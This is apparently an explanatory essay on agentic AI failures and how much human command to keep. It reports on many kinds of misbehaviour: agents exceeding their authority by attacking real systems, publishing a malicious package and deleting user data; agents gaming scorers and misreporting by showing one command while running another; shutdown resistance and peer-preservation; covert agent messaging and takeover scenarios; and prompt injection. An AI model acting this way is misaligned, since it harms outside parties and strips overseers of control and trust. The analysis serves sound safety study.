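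In the same August article that reported people's 13.6% detection rate, Anthropic still recommended that users review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The engineer at Gusto already works this way, deciding when to review by weighing the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Checking a few consequential sessions closely takes much less attention than answering hundreds of prompts a day.

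## What can go wrong when the loop runs without human command

The engineer at Gusto pays close attention to changes in live systems, but few sessions get that much attention. According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries back, found that agents' failures carry distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. These failures can begin when the agent senses, plans or acts, and repeating the loop can make any of them worse.

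### Sensing: outside instructions and a misjudged situation

A language model reads the user's request and any emails or web pages in its context window as one text, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from data. Prompt injection exploits this. For example, a customer could add a sentence to her complaint that claims to come from the shop's manager and orders a refund. If the model follows it and nobody has to approve refunds, the money goes out at once. An employee who had to approve the refund could ask why the manager wanted it, but only if the approval request showed where the order came from.

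The misleading text can also come from another agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated test computers during internal evaluations of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents meant to work separately had found a way to leave each other messages. One agent was preparing to run code on Hugging Face's servers but paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the other had no authority to give it.

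An agent can also misjudge where it is. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Each model was doing a security exercise that required it to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no human turns.

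Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which decided to publish a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model expected its practice target to install the package. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model generally described all this as happening in a simulation.

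The evidence available to the model suggested that the system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model the tool results from the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. The model acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88% of its answers shortly after it committed to its plan, but in about 15% by action 250.

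When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now describes Claude's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic also found hints of unspoken doubt when it examined the model's internal state, but it treats these hints as weak evidence.

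Per-step approval could have prevented the upload, which was a distinct and recognisable action. However, the approver would have had to review some 1,400 actions before reaching it, and would probably have shared the staff's belief that the test was offline. To someone who believes that, publishing a package in a simulated repository looks like a fair move in the exercise. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have had the same problem. When Anthropic ran it on the record of the run, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

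### Planning: gaps in the goal, proxies and lost instructions

A goal is underspecified if it leaves out limits that its author would have insisted on. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems the model could attack. After more than 1,800 unsuccessful actions against its practice target, Claude Opus 4.7 looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with nearly the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's website from the exercise network. It then downloaded user records and deleted an account.

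Anthropic replayed parts of this run. With nothing changed, the model acted against the real website about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, mostly for reading pages, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had the facts about the company but no statement of what it was allowed to do. Human approval can fill this sort of gap, since a person asked to approve an attack on a named website could have refused if they noticed that the name was slightly wrong.

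An agent may also pursue a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its developers want. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) calls it "specification drift" when an agent moves away from the intended objective as it makes progress on an imperfect measure, such as its own critique of its work. In the OpenAI incident, the proxy was a passing mark from an automated scorer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board.

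Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer of their test, so that they could fool it. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an independent investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that she had expected to find agents stealing answer keys. Most of the agents already had the right answers, because they had found a way to work them out without doing the exercise. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack could not have improved their marks.

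Sometimes the user states a limit, but the agent loses it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw work on her email. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. She said the summary left out her instruction. The agent began deleting messages. One of its commands included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox", with exceptions for recent mail and a list of messages to keep.

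*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, explains that a compression method designed to keep what the task needs can drop a safety constraint that never comes up until the agent violates it.

The account depends on Yue's posts and screenshots, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails. Yue also diagnosed the cause herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she said that, before the incident, she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed something.

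Whatever the cause, a harness that required approval for each step would very probably have saved Yue's emails, because the commands were plainly deletions and she wanted to be asked. She had told the agent to get her approval, but that instruction existed only as text in the context window.

### Acting: lasting, fast and widespread effects

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had made a similar request in July 2025 while trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told it not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted the live database during a declared freeze on changes. SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data* (2025) describes screenshots of the agent's output acknowledging that it had disregarded a directive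 to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand. It also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. That explanation is poor evidence of why it ran the command, since the agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered, which was easy to check.

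If the harness had required Lemkin to approve every database command, the deletion could not have run without his approval. Any request to change live data during a freeze would have been a warning, so he would have had a good chance of refusing it even if he had become careless about other prompts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which works whether or not users read the prompts.

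Lemkin's loss turned out to be reversible, but a user often can't know that in advance. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that held a finished season of television. An alert or a record of the run may help explain such a deletion, but it can't restore the work.

The faster an agent acts, the less time a supervisor has to react. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation about Claude Code. At an even pace, that is about 466 files a second, so a user who took ten seconds to notice and stop the agent would lose more than 4,600 files. Requiring approval beforehand avoids this problem, but a single command can delete thousands of files, so their safety may depend on how well the user understands one approval prompt.

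When many copies of an agent run at once, one copy's discovery can change what the others do. According to Cotra, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated in the OpenAI incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work and shared credentials and ways of getting around the restrictions, so an agent that would have failed alone could start from what another had found.

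People were slow to understand what was happening. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, and an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not learn how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board, but the agents had a new one by July 8. An alert led to a full investigation on July 19. Anthropic took even longer with one of its four incidents, which dated from January 2026 but wasn't discovered until August.

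Requiring a person to approve every step of 1,200 agents would have been impractical, and an approver who saw one agent leave a harmless-looking note could easily have missed its importance. Cotra reports that in about 7% of the transcripts her team studied, the agent pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but an approver who relied on the same display would have approved the wrong command. OpenAI found afterwards that its automated reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. It also concluded that its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

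### Repetition: how errors add up

Even a small risk at each step becomes large over a long run. Suppose each step has a probability p of a serious error, and a check catches a share c of those errors before they take effect. If the steps are independent, the chance that a run of n steps goes cleanly is:

P = (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error and nothing checks the work, the probability of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table also includes the catch rates of the human testers and the automated reviewer in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

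| Check | Serious errors that get through, per step | 10 clean steps | 100 clean steps | 1,000 clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| Catches 13.6% | 0.864% | 92% | 42% | 0.02% |
| Catches 89% | 0.11% | 99% | 90% | 33% |

When error rates are small, a check that catches a fraction c of errors lets an agent run about 1/(1 − c) times as many steps at the same risk. The testers' catch rate would allow about 16% more steps, and the reviewer's about nine times as many. If a company adds the reviewer and then lets its agents run ten times as long, the risk returns to roughly what it was without the reviewer.

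The 1% figure is an illustration. The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that one error does not affect the chance of another, and that the check is equally good throughout. *The Horizon Gap* calls the formula a useful null model but not an established law. It argues that real runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

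Suppose errors cluster so that nine runs in ten have none, even without a check, while in the tenth every step has a 10% chance of a serious error. The overall average is still 1% per step, but the bad runs average about ten serious errors each over 100 steps. A check that catches 89% of these errors would still let at least one through in two-thirds of the bad runs.

A check may also fail throughout a run. When Anthropic applied Claude Code's automated reviewer to records of three of its incidents, the reviewer would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an unreleased research model's. That model's attack looked much like an ordinary security exercise, and the reviewer had instructions not to block the exercise's intended activity.

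The formula leaves out an agent's ability to repair errors using feedback. A programming agent that breaks a function may see a test fail on the next step and fix the function. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and a 20% chance of repairing an existing one, the probability that an unrepaired mistake is present settles at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, however long the run continues. This helps explain why agents do well in programming, where, as Reid and colleagues point out, programs can check the results and errors surface quickly. They contrast this with long-range planning, where there may be nothing to check a plan against and early errors affect every later step.

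An agent can use feedback to correct a mistake only if the feedback reveals it. If the shop's agent mistakenly refunds a genuine payment, the refund tool still returns a success message, so nothing prompts the model to check the refund. Even when feedback does reveal a mistake, the agent can't undo an irreversible action.

The loop can compound an error because the model's past output becomes part of its next input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the tasks required no reasoning. Accuracy still fell on longer tasks, partly because earlier mistakes in a model's output made further mistakes more likely. The paper calls this self-conditioning and distinguishes it from the general difficulty of handling a long text. Self-conditioning only affects the steps after a first error, so it makes 63% of runs worse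 but doesn't change the 37% chance of a clean run.

### When stopping fails

Stopping a loop soon after it goes wrong limits the harm. Over about three minutes, Yue sent her agent several messages, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Shutting down the program, unlike sending a message, does not depend on how the model responds.

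Anthropic measured how quickly an instruction loses its effect. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, it inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it read before acting, 55% of the time when one turn of its own work came in between, and 40% of the time after three turns. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. These results favour checks at the moment of action over instructions at the start. However, in the few replays where Anthropic simulated a block by the automated reviewer, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

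The unreleased research model stopped by itself after attacking several outside systems, when it recognised the name of a real company and declared it out of scope. But when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and about a 90% chance within 400. If the same reasoning led it to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

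Some agents had no good way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's computer that it mistook for part of the exercise. An approver would have seen the first failed attempt and could have ended the run before the agent harmed an outsider.

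The research model's own target had also gone offline before the model turned to other systems. When Anthropic replayed the episode and offered the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of discovering the problem. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they reasoned longer.

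### Resistance to correction and the pursuit of power

The larger worry is that people could lose control of capable agents that resist being stopped or corrected. An agent cannot finish its task if it is switched off, and money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for almost any task. A sufficiently capable agent might therefore protect itself and acquire power in pursuit of an ordinary goal, even if it has no fear of being switched off.

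Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave models tasks and set up a mechanism to shut them down before they finished. Some models interfered with the mechanism in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates differed greatly between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

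Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation. The company's interpretability team examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in an earlier version of this kind of test and found that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal. When the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the model no longer resisted. This is good evidence against a drive for self-preservation in that model. It is less reassuring about control, because a person who tells an agent not to interfere with shutdown should not also have to explain that the instruction takes priority over the task.

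*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports behaviour that is harder to explain as the pursuit of an assigned task. Every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes tried to protect itself or another model, for instance by disabling a shutdown process or copying the other model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune for *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting other models. The models learned of their relationship with the other model from documents in the test environment. Fortune also describes Google DeepMind research that traced earlier findings, such as models using blackmail to avoid shutdown, largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the original goal. The same objection doesn't quite apply to Song's results, but researchers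 still designed the situations to bring out such behaviour.

The Hugging Face incident is more informative in some respects because it was not designed to test resistance. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Cotra found agents that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something, and she was surprised by how willingly they did it. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. It also found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the test's infrastructure, and that these attempts became more common during the run.

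Cotra considers the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She points to growth in the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their deceptiveness. She thinks another increase of that size could lead agents to maintain a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Writing in August 2026, she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. They could then recruit more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the hidden group could gain control of the development of later models, at a time when governments and armed forces might depend on them.

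Each of these steps could fail, and nobody can measure progress toward takeover as a percentage. Agents disrupted each other's work, some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, so the group was far from a single coherent opponent. The agents also operated with reduced safeguards. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the harness and system prompt of its public product could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. One reader of Cotra's article suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for systems that were simply trying very hard to complete a task. The reader's explanation fits the attack on the scorer better than the sacrifices for other agents.

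Anthropic's incidents support a narrower concern. The company found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight, and its newer models behaved better. In a simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its more capable successor, Mythos 5.1, so greater capability doesn't always bring more of this behaviour. But the newer model took such actions only when it had stated that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in these tests. The tests don't show how often it would act the same way after mistaking a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 had.

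## How much human command to keep

People who worry about these failures disagree about the remedy. Some would not build the most autonomous agents. Others would build systems that only give advice, let agents act within fixed limits, or have a second model check each step. A company can combine several of these approaches, but each puts human decisions in a different place.

### No fully autonomous agents

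The more control people hand to an agent, the greater the risks to people, argue Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They worked at Hugging Face, the company whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. They divide AI systems into five levels by how much of the program the model controls:

- The output of a simple processor has no effect on what the program does next.
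- A router chooses between paths that a developer wrote.
- At the tool-call level, the model chooses a function and the inputs to it.
- A multi-step agent decides what to do next and whether to continue.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

Up to the fourth level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code can open a security hole that no developer foresaw.

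Mitchell and colleagues considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values. For privacy, safety and security, only the risks grow, while for efficiency and helpfulness the benefits grow too. They found "no clear benefit" that would justify full autonomy. They also described a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

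One proposal is to build semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. Developers would state each system's level of autonomy, build reliable ways to override it, and find ways to verify that it cannot escape its limits. The evidence comes from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports rather than accident rates, so it supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy but doesn't show how fast.

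It is also unclear which systems they would rule out. Their table puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top level. That would include the coding agents now in wide use, even one that asks permission before every command, and giving those up would be a great loss. But their text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a coding agent confined to a test computer would be acceptable, and the proposal would amount to requiring limits that agents can't get around.

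The narrower ban would have few drawbacks, but most of the failures described so far could still happen. The shop's unattended agent writes no code and belongs at the fourth level, yet it can keep refunding the wrong payments all night. A ranking based on who wrote the code is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do with its tools.

### Systems that advise but do not act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then shows the user that action, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action.

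Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can ignore it, and misleading her would serve no goal of the program. He thought even a very intelligent system could work this way and would be far safer than an agent.

A developer could turn the fifteen-line harness into a tool of this kind by replacing the line that executes a tool call with one that displays it. A person would then be in command of every action but would also have to carry each one out. The developer could reverse the change just as easily.

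Karnofsky answered three objections. The first was that very advanced AI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. He disagreed with both claims, and thought a tool could rewrite itself for a set number of rounds and become a better tool. The second was that a tool may need more data, and collecting data is itself an action. He replied that the tool could recommend what to collect, and that developers could later let it skip particular human reviews once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This is sensible, but it could also gradually turn a tool into an agent. The third was that competitors would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He thought this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

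The essayist Gwern gave a fuller version of the argument about competition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of it relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only some of its steps. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a decision takes, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most:

S = 1/h

If a person causes half the delay in a trading system, improving the rest of the system can at most double its speed. Suppose the shop's model needs one minute for a complaint and the employee needs four. Then h, the human share of the delay, is 0.8, and improving the model can make the process at most 1.25 times as fast. Removing the employee would make it five times as fast. As the model gets faster, removing the employee speeds up the process by a larger factor, so the company gains more by doing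 it.

Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can also work as a tool by not acting, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern acknowledged that this assumes the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. The argument also covers only performance, and an agent that does better on average may still cause a disaster that a person using a tool would have had the chance to prevent.

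*Tools want to become agents* describes another source of pressure. Suppose someone asks a powerful AI tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it pursue the goal itself. Somebody would still have to accept that plan, but it would be tempting.

Gwern also did not expect human checks to make tools safe. A tool's summary may leave out the drawback of its suggestion, and people check less as they come to trust the tool. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. As the programs improved, by about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes just a misplaced click. But chess favours machines because everything relevant is on the board, whereas an agent's user may know things the agent does not.

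Gwern's economic prediction has mostly come true. Coding assistants that once suggested changes now make them, and Claude Code no longer asks for approval of each action by default. Gwern acknowledged that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious kind of adviser called Scientist AI. In their view, dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals. One component would generate theories that explain a set of observations. Another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

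The Scientist AI design responds to two ways models may pick up goals. Models learn to imitate text by people, who have goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for getting results. A Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it. In the shop example, it would treat it as a fact that the customer wrote "you charged me twice", and would assign a probability to the hypothesis that there was a second payment.

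Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events, as when an election forecast affects the election. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. They argue that it could still speed up research by helping to design experiments for people to carry out.

With such an adviser, people would make every decision and give up whatever an agent could have done on its own. They could also use its answers to cause harm, and Bengio and colleagues mention the design of biological weapons. A user might turn the system into an agent, deliberately or by accident. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents despite the risks, so they also want to use a Scientist AI to check what those agents propose to do.

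### Autonomy within limits

A company that wants its agents to act can still restrict what they can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates two things a company can adjust. An agent's "action-space" is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy depends on how detailed its instructions are and how much people are involved.

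Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more autonomy should have less power to change things, because people have fewer chances to correct it. In their view, an agent that reads new legislation and posts summaries on an internal dashboard can run unattended, since it can't alter any official record. An agent that updates official records can have powerful tools if an official triggers each step. The hardest arrangement to justify is an agent that files contracts from start to finish and writes to official records along the way. They also point out that approval doesn't make an action reversible. A refund is just as hard to recover if an employee approved it as if the agent issued it alone.

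Restricted permissions are the most dependable limit, provided that software outside the model enforces them. An email agent whose login cannot delete messages will not delete any, even if it loses the instruction not to. But it also can't delete the messages its owner wants gone, so somebody has to delete them or grant the permission temporarily.

Isolation limits the damage when an agent needs broad powers, for example to test its hacking ability. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues want models capable of hacking cut off from the internet by default. An engineer would then have to decide to open a connection, whereas in Anthropic's incidents the connection was open without staff realising. Engineers would still need to test the barrier from the inside before a run. An agent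 may also look for a way through, and Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks.

People can approve an agent's plan, its irreversible actions, or both. Reviewing the plan lets them correct a mistaken aim before work begins, and reviewing an irreversible action gives them a last chance to prevent harm by refusing it. Safin and Balta suggest "write staging", which lets an agent do most of the work before anyone has to decide. The agent might create a pending note in a case file, which a caseworker can amend before submitting it. A person then makes one decision about the finished work instead of approving each edit. This depends on someone correctly identifying which actions are hard to undo, and a command that looks routine can include one.

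A log lets people find out what happened, correct what they can and change the limits. It should record what the harness executed and be stored where the agent cannot edit it. The agent's own account is not enough, because some agents have displayed one command while running another.

To work, a stop control has to end the program and its sub-agents without relying on the model to obey a message. It should also revoke the agent's passwords and access keys, in case a copy is running elsewhere. Stopping an agent can be risky because it may interrupt a job halfway. If the shop stops its agent after it issues a refund but before it records the refund in the customer's file, the next employee to open the file may refund her again.

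Under this approach, people command the agent mostly in advance, by setting limits, and then at a few selected moments. The agent chooses everything else. Deciding on the limits and updating them as the agent's tools change takes a good deal of work.

A company can also enforce these limits only where it has authority. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In a system that a company runs alone, it can control every agent. On a platform that several companies share, it depends on rules the companies have agreed on. On the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents. If a customer's own agent argues with a shop's agent about a refund, the shop can limit what its agent gives away but not what the customer's agent tries.

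### The limits applied to the duplicate charge

For the customer who believes that the shop has charged her $40 twice, the limits might look like this:

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find the account of the customer who wrote | Runs freely | It changes nothing |
| List her payments and orders | Runs freely | The agent needs both to recognise a hold |
| Add a note to her file | Runs freely | Staff can correct it |
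| Send a standard message that explains a hold or confirms an approved refund | Runs freely | The wording is fixed, and code checks the payment record first |
| Send any other reply | Needs a person | It may promise money, and the shop can't take it back |
| Refund a completed payment | Needs a person | The money is hard to recover |
| Cancel a hold | Needs a person | The hold may belong to a genuine second order |
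| Refund more than the original amount, or to a different card | Barred | This task never requires it |
| Open another customer's account | Barred | This task never requires it |
| Change the agent's permissions, the approval rules or the log | Barred | It could remove every other limit |

In her case, the model looks up the account and the payments, finds that the second entry is a hold, and sends the standard explanation. No employee takes part, so she gets her answer even at night. If both payments had been completed, the model would propose a refund for an employee to approve, and the request should show the status of both entries.

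Suppose the shop receives 100 such complaints, of which 80 concern holds and 20 concern real duplicate payments. A hold takes two lookups and a reply, and a duplicate payment takes a refund as well. If employees had to approve every step, they would make 80 × 3 + 20 × 4 = 320 decisions. Under the table's rules, they approve only the 20 refunds. They are more likely to read 20 requests properly than 320, though each refund has to wait for an employee.

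The shop could shorten that wait by letting small refunds through automatically. It would need a daily limit on their total as well as a limit on each one, because 1,000 refunds of $20 add up to $20,000. With a daily limit of $500, the shop could lose no more than that per day on automatic refunds, whatever went wrong with the model.

The limits also restrict what a dishonest customer can achieve. If a complaint contains a forged order from the manager, the worst direct result is a request to refund a genuine payment to the original card, and an employee can refuse that request.

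A mistake of omission is harder to catch. If the payment record wrongly lists a completed payment as a hold, the agent sends the customer the standard explanation instead of a refund. The agent doesn't need approval when it issues no refund, so no one at the shop notices the mistake unless the customer writes again. An employee could look for such mistakes by reading a sample of closed complaints each week.

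### An automated reviewer at each step

A company can instead have another model check every action, which avoids wearing out an employee. Claude Code's reviewer stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did. But people then exercise command only by instructing the reviewer and choosing what it should block. They decide on a particular action only if the reviewer refers it to them. The reviewer also adds computing costs, and the company loses time when it stops legitimate work.

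Bengio's group has worked out how a Scientist AI could do this job. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a predictor that estimates the probability of a specified harm if an action goes ahead (p₁) and if the system refrains (p₀). A guardrail, a program that decides what the system may do, then compares the two on a scale called log-odds. It blocks the action if:

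ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) > α

The threshold α is how much extra risk people are willing to accept. Suppose an action would raise the chance of deleting a customer's records from 0.1% to 1%. The difference in log-odds is about 2.3, so a guardrail with α = 2 blocks the action and one with α = 3 allows it. An increase from one in a million to one in 100,000 gives almost the same difference. A single threshold would therefore treat the two alike, so whoever sets α has to consider how bad each harm would be and how likely it already is.

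A guardrail is useless if its predictor has the goal of letting harm through. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. It should learn only to explain a fixed set of data. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors should be rare among possible predictors, and nothing in the training would favour them. Under these and other assumptions, they prove that training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor.

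The proof does not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. It also covers only dangers that the available data supports, so a hazard that has left no trace in the data could get through. A perfectly honest reviewer that saw the customer's complaint but not her payment list could only estimate how often such complaints turn out to concern holds. Most of the wrong approvals that Yang and colleagues examined resulted from missing information, which honesty alone would not supply.

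So far the proof applies only to a design. The paper states requirements for the software that would separate claims from facts, but gives no finished method for it. Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, to build the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, that work was still under way in November 2026. The 2025 proposal also included a quicker version, which would adapt an existing language model into a guardrail. Its assurances would be weaker, because the model would already have been trained in ways that Bengio and colleagues distrust.

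Today's reviewers are themselves language models, so an agent and its reviewer may fail together. In experiments, models have sometimes protected other models from being shut down. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that such behaviour may come from imitating human drives, which a Scientist AI is meant to avoid. The paper still treats the Scientist AI as one part of an arrangement that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

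An automated reviewer that examines one action at a time may approve every one of 1,000 small refunds, while a daily limit stops them without any need to assess each refund. A reviewer can help catch foolish actions that fixed limits allow. A company that uses both still has the limits as a defence when the reviewer makes a mistake.

### Who answers for the result

Checks at each step may prevent harm, but someone still has to answer for the harm that gets through. Willison argues that this is why agents cannot simply replace staff. People can take responsibility for what they do and learn from their mistakes, whereas it makes no sense to put an AI agent on a "performance improvement plan". He quotes a 1979 IBM training slide, according to which a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision.

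The premise is sound for present systems, since no one can hold a program to account by fining or dismissing it. The conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. Companies already answer for decisions that no individual made. If the shop's fixed pipeline refunds the wrong payment, the shop bears the loss and someone there is responsible for the pipeline. The slide is a good reason to name a person who answers for what an agent does, but that person doesn't have to approve each step.

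Human approval can even put responsibility on the wrong person. Suppose an employee approves a mistaken refund from a screen that shows only the amount and the customer's name. Her click appears in the log, so she looks responsible, although the screen's designer left out the one fact she needed. A fair division of responsibility would take into account what each person knew and could change.

Feng and colleagues note researchers' concern that it is becoming harder to trace who is accountable for AI systems' actions. One reason is that several companies may contribute to a single agent. If an agent issues a wrong refund, the shop, the harness supplier and the model developer could each blame another. IMDA therefore recommends that organisations define the responsibilities of their own staff and of outside suppliers.

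### What the rules require

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition covers AI systems in general, including many that only give advice. It sets no minimum number of steps that a system must take alone, so it doesn't support the idea that sustained autonomy makes a system an agent.

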